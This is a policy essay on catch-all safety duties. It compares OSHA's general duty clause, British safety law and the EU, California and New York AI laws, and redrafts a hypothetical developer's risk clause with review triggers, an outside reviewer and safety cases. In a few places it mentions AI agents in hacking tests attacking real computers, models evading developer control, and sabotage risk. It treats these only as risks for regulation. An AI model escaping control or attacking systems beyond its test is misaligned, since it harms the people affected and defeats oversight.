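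OSHA had an unusually easy time showing that SeaWorld could have reduced the risk, because SeaWorld did so after Brancheau's death. It required trainers to stay behind a barrier or at a minimum distance from Tilikum, and it stopped trainers from performing in deep water with any of its whales. The court concluded that SeaWorld could use similar protections when trainers worked with its other whales, and that OSHA didn't have to specify exactly how.

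SeaWorld argued that it had no fair notice of what the clause required. The judges replied that it could have foreseen needing precautions it had already used after earlier incidents. California inspectors had also warned, after an attack at SeaWorld's San Diego park, that no one could guarantee trainers' safety in the water with killer whales.

OSHA had proposed a $70,000 fine for a "willful" violation, but an administrative judge found only a "serious" one and imposed $7,000. The order to keep trainers at a distance was more important than the fine because it changed how SeaWorld ran its shows. But the appeals court's ruling came more than four years after the accident.

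Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, dissented. He compared the shows with football, stock car racing and other activities whose participants willingly accept a risk of injury, and asked who should decide when that risk is too great. The majority thought Congress had already decided this by placing the duty on employers without an exception for workers who accept the danger. An auditor would face a similar problem with "unacceptable" risk, but the court had the authority to settle it.

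The government has since moved towards Kavanaugh's position. In July 2025, OSHA proposed to stop using the clause against hazards that are "inherent and inseparable" from some professions, according to the National Law Review's *OSHA Proposes Dozens of Deregulatory Rules*. Morgan Lewis' *OSHA's Aggressive Deregulatory Efforts Begin* (2025) describes the proposal as part of a package meant to reduce the burden on business. A general duty in law is harder to rewrite than a company's policy, but the agency enforcing it can still try to narrow it.

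### When enforcement fails

OSHA has no specific standard for heat, so it has used the general duty clause to cite employers for heat hazards too. In August 2012, a 60-year-old roofer suffered heat stroke and died of complications. OSHA cited his employer, A.H. Sturgill Roofing, but the Review Commission overturned the citation in February 2019. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* reports that the Commission found the heat index that day had not reached even the "caution" level on the National Weather Service's chart, and that OSHA had not shown the work was strenuous.

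The roofer's death shows only that the heat was dangerous for him that day. The Commission wanted evidence that the conditions were hazardous by an independent measure. This protects employers from being judged in hindsight, but it also means OSHA can lose a case even when a worker has died in the way it feared.

The D.C. Circuit's opinion in the SeaWorld case describes other citations that failed, each at a different point in the test. In 2006, OSHA could not show that the Postal Service's reflective clothing was inadequate or that the clothing OSHA proposed would have protected letter carriers better. In a 1995 case, an apartment management company was not responsible for failing to prevent violence by residents, because it could not control them. OSHA also cited the chemical company Pelron for the "possibility" that ethylene oxide would accumulate in its plant. The Commission rejected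 this in 1986 because nobody could eliminate the possibility, and the D.C. Circuit later observed that the only remedy would apparently have been to close the plant.

OSHA's record on heat gives some idea of how often it uses the general duty clause. It issued at least 348 heat citations under the clause from 1986 to 2023, according to the National Law Review's *It's Getting Hot in Here* (2024). Of these, 85 came before 2001, so the average from 2001 on was about 11 a year. Between April 2022 and December 2024, OSHA conducted about 7,000 heat inspections and issued 60 citations under the clause, or roughly one for every 117 inspections, according to a report carried by Postal Times. Employers often challenge these citations successfully, according to the same report, but it gives no success rate.

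The low number of citations could mean that most employers took sensible precautions, or that OSHA avoided cases it expected to lose. OSHA knows how many workplaces it inspected, but when a developer reports no action under its catch-all clause, outsiders don't know how often anyone checked whether the clause applied.

OSHA can act before anyone is injured, but its *Field Operations Manual* requires inspectors to document that employees were exposed to the hazard within the previous six months. An accident makes a hazard much easier to prove, as in the SeaWorld case.

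Kaplow's analysis explains why OSHA might eventually want a rule on heat, since hot days are common and the same dispute keeps recurring. In 2012, the year of the roofer's death, the head of OSHA rejected a petition for a heat standard, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses. The agency proposed one in August 2024, and OSHA's *Heat Injury and Illness Prevention in Outdoor and Indoor Work Settings* says the standard would set out employers' duties more clearly. A law professor quoted in the Postal Times report argued that OSHA may do better with its existing tools, because a major rule takes ten years and politicians weaken it in the process.

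### Britain's reversed burden of proof

Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* requires employers to protect their employees' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a coal-mining case in 1949, British courts have interpreted this phrase to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. For example, an employer would probably have to install a £2,000 machine guard even if it prevented only £1,500 worth of harm.

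There is plenty of room to argue about what is "reasonably practicable", and the employer loses if the argument is inconclusive. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, when an employer is on trial for failing in a duty qualified by those words, "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The prosecution must still show that the employer failed to keep people safe, but it doesn't need to prove that a better precaution was practical. OSHA lost the National Realty case because it failed to prove that.

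Hansard's *Health and safety breaches proof*, a parliamentary record, gives the government's reason for placing this burden of proof on defendants. When a member of Parliament asked the employment minister, Harold Walker, to return the burden to the prosecution, Walker refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable because the Act required them to. A company that has done so should be able to produce the evidence, and it knows its own machines and methods better than a prosecutor does.

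One objection to section 40 is that the accused should not have to prove their innocence in a criminal trial. *Health and safety prosecutions*, by the law firm CMS, reports that one Crown Court judge relied on human rights law to soften the section, so that an employer needed only enough evidence to raise the issue, not to prove its case. The Court of Appeal restored the full burden in December 2002 in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, which appears to have settled the matter, according to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof*.

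A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of the burden of proof. Suppose prosecutors bring 1,000 cases, and the employer had done everything reasonably practicable in 600 of them. Suppose also that the evidence is clear in 70 percent of cases, both where the employer did enough and where it did not. The evidence is then unclear in 300 cases, including 180 where the employer did enough and 120 where it did not.

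All 300 employers are acquitted if the prosecution bears the burden of proof, including the 120 who broke the law, whereas all 300 are convicted if the accused bears it, including the 180 who did nothing wrong. But employers who bear the burden can respond by keeping better records. If those who did enough could prove it 95 percent of the time, the number of them convicted would fall from 180 to 30. When the prosecution bears the burden, a careless employer has an incentive to keep thin records, because they make a conviction less likely.

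SeaWorld illustrates that incentive. Its detailed reports helped staff learn from past incidents, but OSHA also used them to prove that SeaWorld knew about the hazard. A company that had written down less would have been harder to cite, at least until OSHA showed that the rest of the industry knew of the danger.

Even under the British duty, an employer can argue that it wasn't reasonably practicable to guard against a danger nobody could have predicted, but it has to prove this. Records of what it looked for would make that easier, so the employer has a reason to search for hazards. The American clause largely lacks this incentive, because an employer who finds a new hazard also makes it a recognised one.

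In *Legislation and proportionality*, Elliott and Appleby note that more than 650 people a year died at work in Britain when the Act became law, and fewer than 200 a year by the time they wrote. They give the Act some of the credit but accept that other social and economic trends may have contributed. The decline of mining and heavy industry is a likely one. The figures are not enough to separate the effect of the general duty from those trends, let alone to isolate the effect of section 40.

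### Do people behave better under precise standards?

Kaplow expects people to follow rules more closely than standards when they can more easily find out what the rules require. But with a precise rule, people also know exactly how far they can go without breaking it. Experiments on financial reporting suggest that this second effect can outweigh the first.

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments in which chief financial officers decided how to report a lease. Companies often preferred to keep leases off their balance sheets because leases listed there looked like debt. Under one of several tests in the American rules of the time, a lease had to go on the balance sheet if it lasted at least 75 percent of the asset's useful life. A company could rent a machine with a ten-year life for seven years and five months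 and stay under that limit. The international standard's test was whether the lease covered the "major part" of the asset's life, so a company couldn't design a lease around an exact number.

The researchers compared a more precise standard with a less precise one, and companies with strong audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts, with companies with weak ones. The officers were less likely to report aggressively under the less precise standard and agreed with one another more. A strong audit committee also discouraged aggressive reporting, but only under the more precise standard.

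This result counts against the view that precise words always produce more agreement. One explanation is that the officers shared a professional understanding of what a lease was for, and relied on it when they had no numerical threshold to cite. They may also have worried about the consequences if someone later questioned their judgement. This would be a reasonable fear, since juries that evaluate auditors' conduct often show hindsight and outcome bias, according to research discussed in *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?*.

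Accountants have long experience of classifying leases, while AI developers have only recently begun to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and they don't agree on the answer. Developers also face less outside pressure than a finance chief, who has to satisfy auditors and may have to defend a decision to a regulator or a court. Without those pressures, a vague standard might encourage aggressive decisions instead of caution.

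The experiments therefore provide only modest support for catch-all clauses. They measured what people decided in a hypothetical case, not whether an outsider could later prove that someone had decided badly. An imprecise standard could improve behaviour and still be hard to enforce. The audit committee result is also easy to misread, because officers applying the less precise standard were already more cautious, which left a strong committee with less to correct.

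### Which of these conditions frontier AI has

Some dangers from AI would now count as recognised hazards. After the incidents of July 2026, a developer could hardly claim not to know that agents in a hacking test may attack real computers. Because the American test includes what an industry knows, OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures could count against a developer that had never had such an incident. OpenAI's Research Categories, which describe dangers the company is studying but has no thresholds for, could serve as evidence that it recognised those dangers, much as SeaWorld's special rules for Tilikum did in its case.

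But a developer that publishes its concerns about a risk makes it easier to prove that it knew of the risk. If enforcement relied heavily on such recognition, developers might disclose less.

Frontier AI also has a record of near misses, though not of catastrophes on the scale the frameworks describe. Near misses can be enough to show that a danger is real, as SeaWorld's incident reports helped to do even though most concerned trainers who survived. Similar records could support a case about agents escaping from tests, but they would be much less useful for a danger with no history, such as a model that could help design a new kind of weapon.

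The requirement of a feasible remedy would cause more trouble. Some precautions for AI are clearly feasible, such as training a model without live internet access, but others may not be possible yet, such as the security against state attackers that RAND considered. Under the American test, a hazard that an employer cannot feasibly reduce is not a violation. Pelron won partly because closing its plant was apparently the only way to remove the possibility of an accident. A developer could make the same argument about a model that nobody knows how to make safe.

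Developers' own frameworks can be stricter than workplace law on this point. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level and the Seoul commitment both apply even if no adequate safeguard exists. A duty limited to feasible precautions would weaken both promises, unless stopping counted as a feasible precaution.

Workplace regulators can also inspect a business without an invitation, and an employer that disputes the result has to argue before a judge or commission that can rule against it. A voluntary framework creates neither power, even if the developer invites outside reviewers. AI laws have begun to give public authorities some powers of this kind.

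Even with inspectors and courts, the process might be too slow for AI. The SeaWorld case took more than four years from the accident to the appeal court's decision, and the roofing case took about six and a half. Both decisions could still guide employers, because trainers still worked with killer whales and roofers still worked in the heat. OpenAI went from its first High cyber model to its first Critical one in about seven months. A 2030 ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex would probably concern a system that nobody used any more.

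## How do AI laws handle risks they do not name?

The European Union (EU) requires developers of the most capable models to look for serious risks beyond those listed in its rules, and to hold a model back until those risks are acceptable. California's law lists specific catastrophes and otherwise requires developers to keep their own promises, which gives them a reason to promise little. New York's legislature passed a general ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, then dropped it before it took effect. The EU therefore imposes the broadest duty of the three, but it has been able to fine developers for breaching it only since August 2026.

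A law can be general in two separate ways. It can leave its list of risks open, so that it covers dangers nobody has named. It can also impose a general duty, so that a developer has to keep risk low and not just follow a plan.

Suppose hundreds of banks use Larkmoor's latest model to manage investments, and Larkmoor's testers notice that copies of the model tend to sell the same assets within seconds of the same news. Together, the copies could cause a financial crash even though none is malfunctioning. None of the capability thresholds described so far would cover this danger, so whether Larkmoor must act depends on the law.

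### Europe's open list

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" from their most capable general-purpose models. A risk is systemic if it is specific to those models' advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

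This duty is nearly as broad as Larkmoor's catch-all, but it doesn't depend on how the risk appears to the developer. Larkmoor had to assess any reasonably foreseeable systemic risk, even if none of its managers were worried about it.

The Act doesn't specify how a developer should do this. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that describes the steps, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the part on systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties another way.

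The code has signatories identify risks in two ways. First, they must always assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must do so even if their own framework has dropped one of them. OpenAI, for example, stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, but as a signatory it must still assess manipulation for the EU.

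Signatories must also list other risks that their model could pose. They start from the five broad kinds of harm in the Act and take into account past incidents, near misses and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office. They then decide which of these risks are systemic. For each systemic risk, they must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, not only tests for capabilities they already worry about.

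Under these rules, Larkmoor would have trouble ignoring the danger of a crash. The code gives "economic security" as an example of what a model might threaten, and it lists interactions between AI models as a possible source of risk. Larkmoor could still argue that the danger isn't specific to advanced models, since simpler trading programs can also sell all at once. That might be a good argument, but Larkmoor would have to make it to a regulator, which could disagree.

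This step requires more than most developers had promised voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve frameworks, and most scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Signatories then have to set criteria for how much of each risk they will accept. For the four named risks, they must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that signatories decide in advance what they will do if the model improves. For other risks, they may use different "appropriate" criteria if tiers don't suit those risks.

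That flexibility makes the criteria for unnamed risks harder to check, but it keeps those risks in the process. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, a danger that OpenAI can't yet measure doesn't qualify for tracking.

The code also requires a developer to decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, not just each risk separately, because many small risks could add up. The developer must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.

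Signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as withholding or recalling the model and adding safeguards, then assess the risks again. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must repeat this process until every identified risk is acceptable.

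This is a tightening clause. Unlike Anthropic's current duty to delay, it makes no exception for a developer whose competitors are less careful. Its main weakness is that each developer chooses its own criteria for "acceptable", so a developer with a high tolerance for risk could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. However, the developer has to justify its criteria in its framework and, before releasing the model, explain in a report to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable.

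These documents give the regulator much more information than Larkmoor's catch-all would. Signatories must send their unredacted framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. At least once a year after a release, they must assess whether they have followed the framework and whether it is good enough. Homewood and colleagues distinguish the same two kinds of review, although here the developer reviews itself. Signatories must also keep records for ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

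### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on systemic risk began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

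The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a withdrawal order against a frontier developer. This is weak evidence that developers are complying, because a regulator would normally begin by privately asking for information. The attack on Hugging Face happened three weeks before the new powers began, so it wasn't a good test of them either.

The regulator's capacity may be the bigger constraint. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the experts who led the work on this chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They praised its existing staff but warned that urgent deadlines left nobody to watch developments at the frontier. They recommended a separate foresight team and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. Without these, the AI Office could be as slow to notice a danger as OpenAI and Anthropic were in 2026.

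### California's closed list

California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes its successor, SB 53, as "much narrower" and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool.

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

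- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The crash that Larkmoor's testers worry about would not qualify. The banks' models would be doing what their users asked, and selling shares is not a crime. SB 53 also specifically excludes a fall in share value from the damage that counts.

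Some more familiar dangers also fall outside the definition. If a criminal used a model to shut down a power grid but directed every step himself, the attack would not count because it had meaningful human oversight. If a model contributed to 40 separate accidents that each killed ten people, no single accident would reach the threshold, even though 400 people would have died.

The third item makes the list less rigid because it describes what a model does but not how the harm occurs. It could cover a catastrophe nobody had imagined, but only if the model had escaped someone's control and the risk was foreseeable.

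The list is also hard to update. Every year, a state agency has to recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. That review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so legislators would have to amend the law to add a new kind of danger.

### The duty to keep one's own promises

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. But the law doesn't specify how much risk is too much or require a developer to hold back a dangerous model. The legislators wrote in their opening findings that safety would partly depend on developers taking "due care", but they did not make this a duty.

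The state therefore enforces whatever the company has written. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can sue.

It is unclear how anyone would count violations. If Larkmoor's staff used a model for 100 days without a safeguard its framework required, the maximum penalty might be $1 million if the whole period counted as one violation, or $100 million if each day counted separately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that even what counts as a violation is "legally unclear", and a company and its critics can disagree about this, as in the unresolved dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

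The Attorney General also has to find out about a violation before acting on it. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. But SB 53 creates no inspection body to check whether these reports are complete. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

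SB 53's protections for whistleblowers are fairly strong. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This resembles the reversed burden of proof in British safety law, but it applies only to retaliation, not to disputes about whether the company followed its framework.

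These protections cover only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and only their reports of violations or of dangers that meet the definition of catastrophic risk. A Larkmoor engineer who warned the state about a financial crash would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

### The incentive to promise less

A law that penalises broken promises makes specific promises more expensive than vague ones, because it is easier to prove that a specific promise was broken. Suppose Larkmoor has a 10 percent chance each year of breaking its listed commitment and the same chance of breaking its catch-all, with a $1 million penalty for each breach that is proved. If the Attorney General could prove a breach of the listed commitment 60 percent of the time, the expected cost of that commitment is $60,000 a year. If the Attorney General could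 prove a breach of the catch-all only 5 percent of the time, the catch-all adds $5,000 a year.

| Larkmoor's framework | Expected penalties per year |
|---|---|
| Listed commitment rewritten in vague terms, no catch-all | $5,000 |
| Listed commitment only | $60,000 |
| Listed commitment and vague catch-all | $65,000 |
| Listed commitment and a general duty as easy to prove as the listed one | $120,000 |

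A developer faces the least legal risk when its safety framework is both narrow and vague. Adding a general duty to address unforeseen dangers always adds some liability, and it adds the most when compliance is easy to check. The developer therefore takes on the most legal risk when its framework is both broad and verifiable by outsiders.

The largest penalty in the table is at most about 0.02 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in at least $500 million, so the penalties alone would hardly persuade Larkmoor to rewrite its framework. Its lawyers may worry more about the cost of an investigation, the internal emails it could expose and the publicity. But these concerns also discourage precise promises, which make it easier for someone to start an investigation.

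Larkmoor could also lawfully remove the catch-all. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. This requirement would only make the removal public.

Some parts of SB 53 can limit the protection a developer gets from vague wording. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it has followed its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. If Larkmoor's managers privately concluded that a model could help someone build a biological weapon and then announced that the risk was low, the vagueness of its catch-all wouldn't protect them. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which could help the Attorney General when a company relies on a strained reading of its own promise.

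SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing *catastrophic risks*, a term it uses narrowly. Larkmoor could therefore argue that its catch-all is legally binding only for the three kinds of conduct on the state's list, and that a promise about financial crashes is outside the law even if it appears in the same document. If a court agreed, a catch-all would add less liability than the table suggests, but the state could not enforce the part that covers unnamed dangers.

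### New York's abandoned ban

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer would have had to comply even if its own safety framework promised nothing, and a court, not the company, would have made the final decision on whether a risk was unreasonable.

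The duty was general, but it applied only to a closed list of harms. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The ban would have covered an unforeseen way of making such a weapon, but not the financial crash.

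Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, no longer includes the ban. It largely follows California's approach, in which developers publish frameworks and must keep to them. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, but they created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

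Hochul presented the amended law as building on California's, so that the two states would share a common benchmark. Companies would find one set of requirements easier to follow than two, which is a reason for both states to have the same law, but it doesn't show that the ban was a bad rule.

A better reason to worry about the ban is that an "unreasonable" risk is as hard to measure as Larkmoor's "unacceptable" one, and as easy to judge with hindsight. American courts can rely on decades of cases when they apply the general duty clause for workplaces, but New York's courts would have had no earlier cases to rely on when they first applied the ban.

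Still, now that the ban is gone, New York's law has no general rule against releasing a model if the developer's framework permits it, however dangerous the model is.

### Audits in Illinois

One weakness of California's approach is that it depends on tips and press reports. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which could address this. How much the audits help with unnamed risks depends on the standard the auditor applies.

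An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework can examine only what the framework covers. For Larkmoor's catch-all, she would probably find little more than the reassuring file from the earlier illustrative audit. If Larkmoor had deleted the catch-all, she would have nothing to check on risks the framework does not name.

An auditor who had to judge whether the framework was *adequate* could also ask why nobody had assessed the danger of a crash that Larkmoor's testers had noticed, whether or not Larkmoor had promised to assess it. This would be much closer to enforcing a general duty, but the auditor would need a standard of adequacy that Larkmoor could not write for itself.

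### The laws side by side

| Law | List of risks | General duty | Who judges | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Open, with four named risks in the code | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The Commission, through its AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Closed | None beyond following one's own framework | A court, if the Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation |
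| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Closed | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court, if the Attorney General sues | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Closed | None beyond following one's own framework | A court, if the Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million |

The difference in penalties grows with the size of the company. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times the largest single penalty in California.

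### Principles first, rules later

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way for lawmakers to act early without locking in bad rules. They should begin with broad principles (called "standards" in legal theory), such as a duty to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", and have regulators watch closely how developers apply them. Regulators should gradually add more specific rules as they gain expertise and good practices emerge.

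How specific a requirement should be depends partly on how well people understand the risk and whether they know which actions would reduce it. By these criteria, Schuett and colleagues think a duty to have a safety framework should stay fairly abstract for now. The risks change quickly, capability thresholds are new, nobody has settled on the best way to test for dangerous capabilities, and experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate. Other requirements, such as those covering what information developers must report, can already be specific.

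Oversight is essential to this proposal, because a company left to interpret a principle can choose whatever interpretation suits it. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want regulators to have powers to investigate and to correct bad practices. They suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Developers might also have to submit a safety case before releasing a new model, and independent organisations would check whether developers had followed their own policies.

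The European approach comes closest to this. The AI Act sets the principle, the code of practice turns it into steps without prescribing particular safeguards, and the AI Office sees the developer's reasoning. The main doubt is whether the office has enough expert staff.

California has specific reporting rules, which fit the proposal, but no principle behind them. Schuett and colleagues suggested that legislation could be at least as specific as the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below its thresholds. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds and safeguards, but not to make that promise. New York initially passed the principle with little oversight, but later removed it and added an oversight office.

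Events since 2024 have also cast some doubt on the proposal, which assumes that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, since criticising a plan is usually easier than writing one, but neither the Commission nor California's Attorney General has yet shown in public that it can make that judgement for a frontier model. Schuett and colleagues accept that if their assumptions fail, lawmakers might do better with more rules from the start. They also admit that companies' poor incentives could support either approach, because a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also look for loopholes in a rule.

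I think the case for principles is strongest for risks that laws don't name, because no specific rule can cover them. This also means that rules can never fully replace principles. If regulators came to understand how AI models might cause a financial crash, they could write a rule about trading and add the danger to the list of named risks, but they would still need a general duty to cover whatever they had not yet thought of.

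## How can a general duty be written so that outsiders can check it?

A developer can make a general duty much easier to check, without describing the danger in advance, by tying it to things an outsider can find, such as an event that forces a review, a dated decision, a named person, and a halt that lasts until that person decides. An auditor can then establish whether the company followed the process, but still has to judge whether the decision was sound. A safety case goes further, because the developer has to show that a model's risk is acceptable before going ahead. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted versions of several of these measures, but each kept a good deal of control over who reviews its work and what the reviewers see.

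### Rewriting Larkmoor's catch-all

Larkmoor's catch-all promises "appropriate measures" if a model "appears" to pose an unacceptable risk. Suppose the company keeps that sentence, so that the clause stays as broad as before, and adds to it. Larkmoor's testers feared that the banks' copies of its model could cause a financial crash. That danger is a good test of the expanded clause because none of the company's listed commitments covers it.

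The company starts with events that force a review:

> We will review a model's risk whenever the model acts outside its permissions, an employee objects in writing on safety grounds, or a test result falls outside our forecast range and nobody explains it within five working days. We will log each event in a record that nobody can alter.

A tester who worries about a crash now only has to file an objection, even if her managers disagree. The auditor can compare the event log with the review file. If Larkmoor logged 60 events in a year and skipped the review for six of them, a random check of 20 events would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one skipped review. The old clause gave the auditor nothing to sample. She still has to judge whether the company's explanation of a strange result was good enough, and a danger that causes no incident, worries nobody and shows up in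 no test will produce no event for her to check.

Developers have already used triggers like these. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, even if the model stayed below the threshold. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing serious security alerts covers all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

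Larkmoor next requires a record of what each review decided:

> Each review will end with a signed and dated decision that sets out the evidence, the risks we considered, why we accepted or rejected each one, and what we will do.

The auditor can check that the decision exists, that it came before the release, and that it deals with the objection that led to the review. The date also helps both sides avoid hindsight, because they can use it to establish what the managers knew at the time. It is still a matter of judgement whether the managers' reasons were good.

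Then it says who decides, and by when:

> The Head of Safety will make the decision within ten working days of the event. Only the chief executive may overrule her, in writing, with a copy to the board on the same day.

An auditor can check whether Larkmoor met the deadline by counting days. A deadline can expose even a small lapse. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months in the same update. But the auditor can't use a deadline to judge whether the Head of Safety had enough time, information or independence to decide well.

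So far, Larkmoor could keep selling the model while it thought about the problem. The next sentence changes that:

> Until she signs, we will suspend the activity that led to the review and will not release the model to new customers or give it new permissions.

Delay now costs Larkmoor money, much as the burden of proof in British safety law counts missing evidence against an employer. The auditor can check whether work stopped by comparing the time of the event with computing logs and customer records. However, people could disagree about what counts as "the activity". The sentence also lets banks that already use the model keep it, because suddenly withdrawing it could disrupt the markets too. The Head of Safety must address those banks in her decision.

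An outside reviewer moves some of the remaining judgement out of the company:

> The independent members of our board will appoint a reviewer for three years and pay her in advance. She may read every log, objection and decision, question any employee in private, and extend a suspension by up to 30 days. She will judge our decisions by the criteria for acceptable risk that we published before the event, and publish her conclusions every year.

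Yoshino and Lemos (2026) propose a stricter standard in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They sit on the board that Meta launched in 2019 to oversee its platforms, and they argue that an overseer needs the power to bind the company, secure funding, control over its own membership, and standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient. Larkmoor's reviewer has secure funding and a limited power to bind, but Larkmoor's own board picks her and the company writes the criteria. Outsiders can check whether she got the files she asked for and whether Larkmoor respected a longer suspension. They still have to trust her judgment, rather than Larkmoor's alone, on whether the crash risk was acceptable.

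Reviews create a new problem, which is that a manager can cite a favourable one as a reason to skip something else. Larkmoor's original clause already said that it replaced no other commitment, and the company now spells this out:

> A finding that a model's overall risk is acceptable does not relax, delay or replace any other commitment. We will not weaken a commitment while a review relevant to it is open.

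This is the easiest addition to audit, because the auditor checks the listed commitments as before. She may have to decide whether an amendment "weakens" a commitment, but she can compare the old text with the new.

Finally, Larkmoor promises to learn from what it finds:

> Within 90 days of identifying a danger that this framework does not name, we will either add it, with a test, a threshold and a safeguard, or publish our reasons for leaving it out.

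Unlike OpenAI's 2023 workstream for new risks, this promise has a deadline, so the auditor can check that each new danger in the decisions appears in the next edition of the framework. The benefit grows over time as the list covers more dangers. In the earlier model of Larkmoor's risk, raising the list's coverage from 70 to 80 percent would cut the total risk from 0.37 to 0.28 percent, even if the catch-all had no other effect, provided the safeguards worked equally well on the new entries. Someone must still judge whether the new test measures the right thing, which is difficult for a danger people have only just noticed. Staff may also be tempted to describe a new danger as a variant of an old one to avoid the extra work.

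The rewritten clause still has no consequence of breach. Larkmoor could borrow the withdrawal and public notice from its listed commitment.

### Safety cases

Even after these changes, Larkmoor's clause takes effect only when something goes wrong or somebody objects, whereas a safety case has to exist before the company proceeds. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Larkmoor's catch-all sets the same standard, but a safety case requires the developer to show that it meets the standard.

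Suppose Larkmoor had to write a safety case before it sold its model to banks. The main claim might be that the model has at most a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year. Larkmoor would then divide this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

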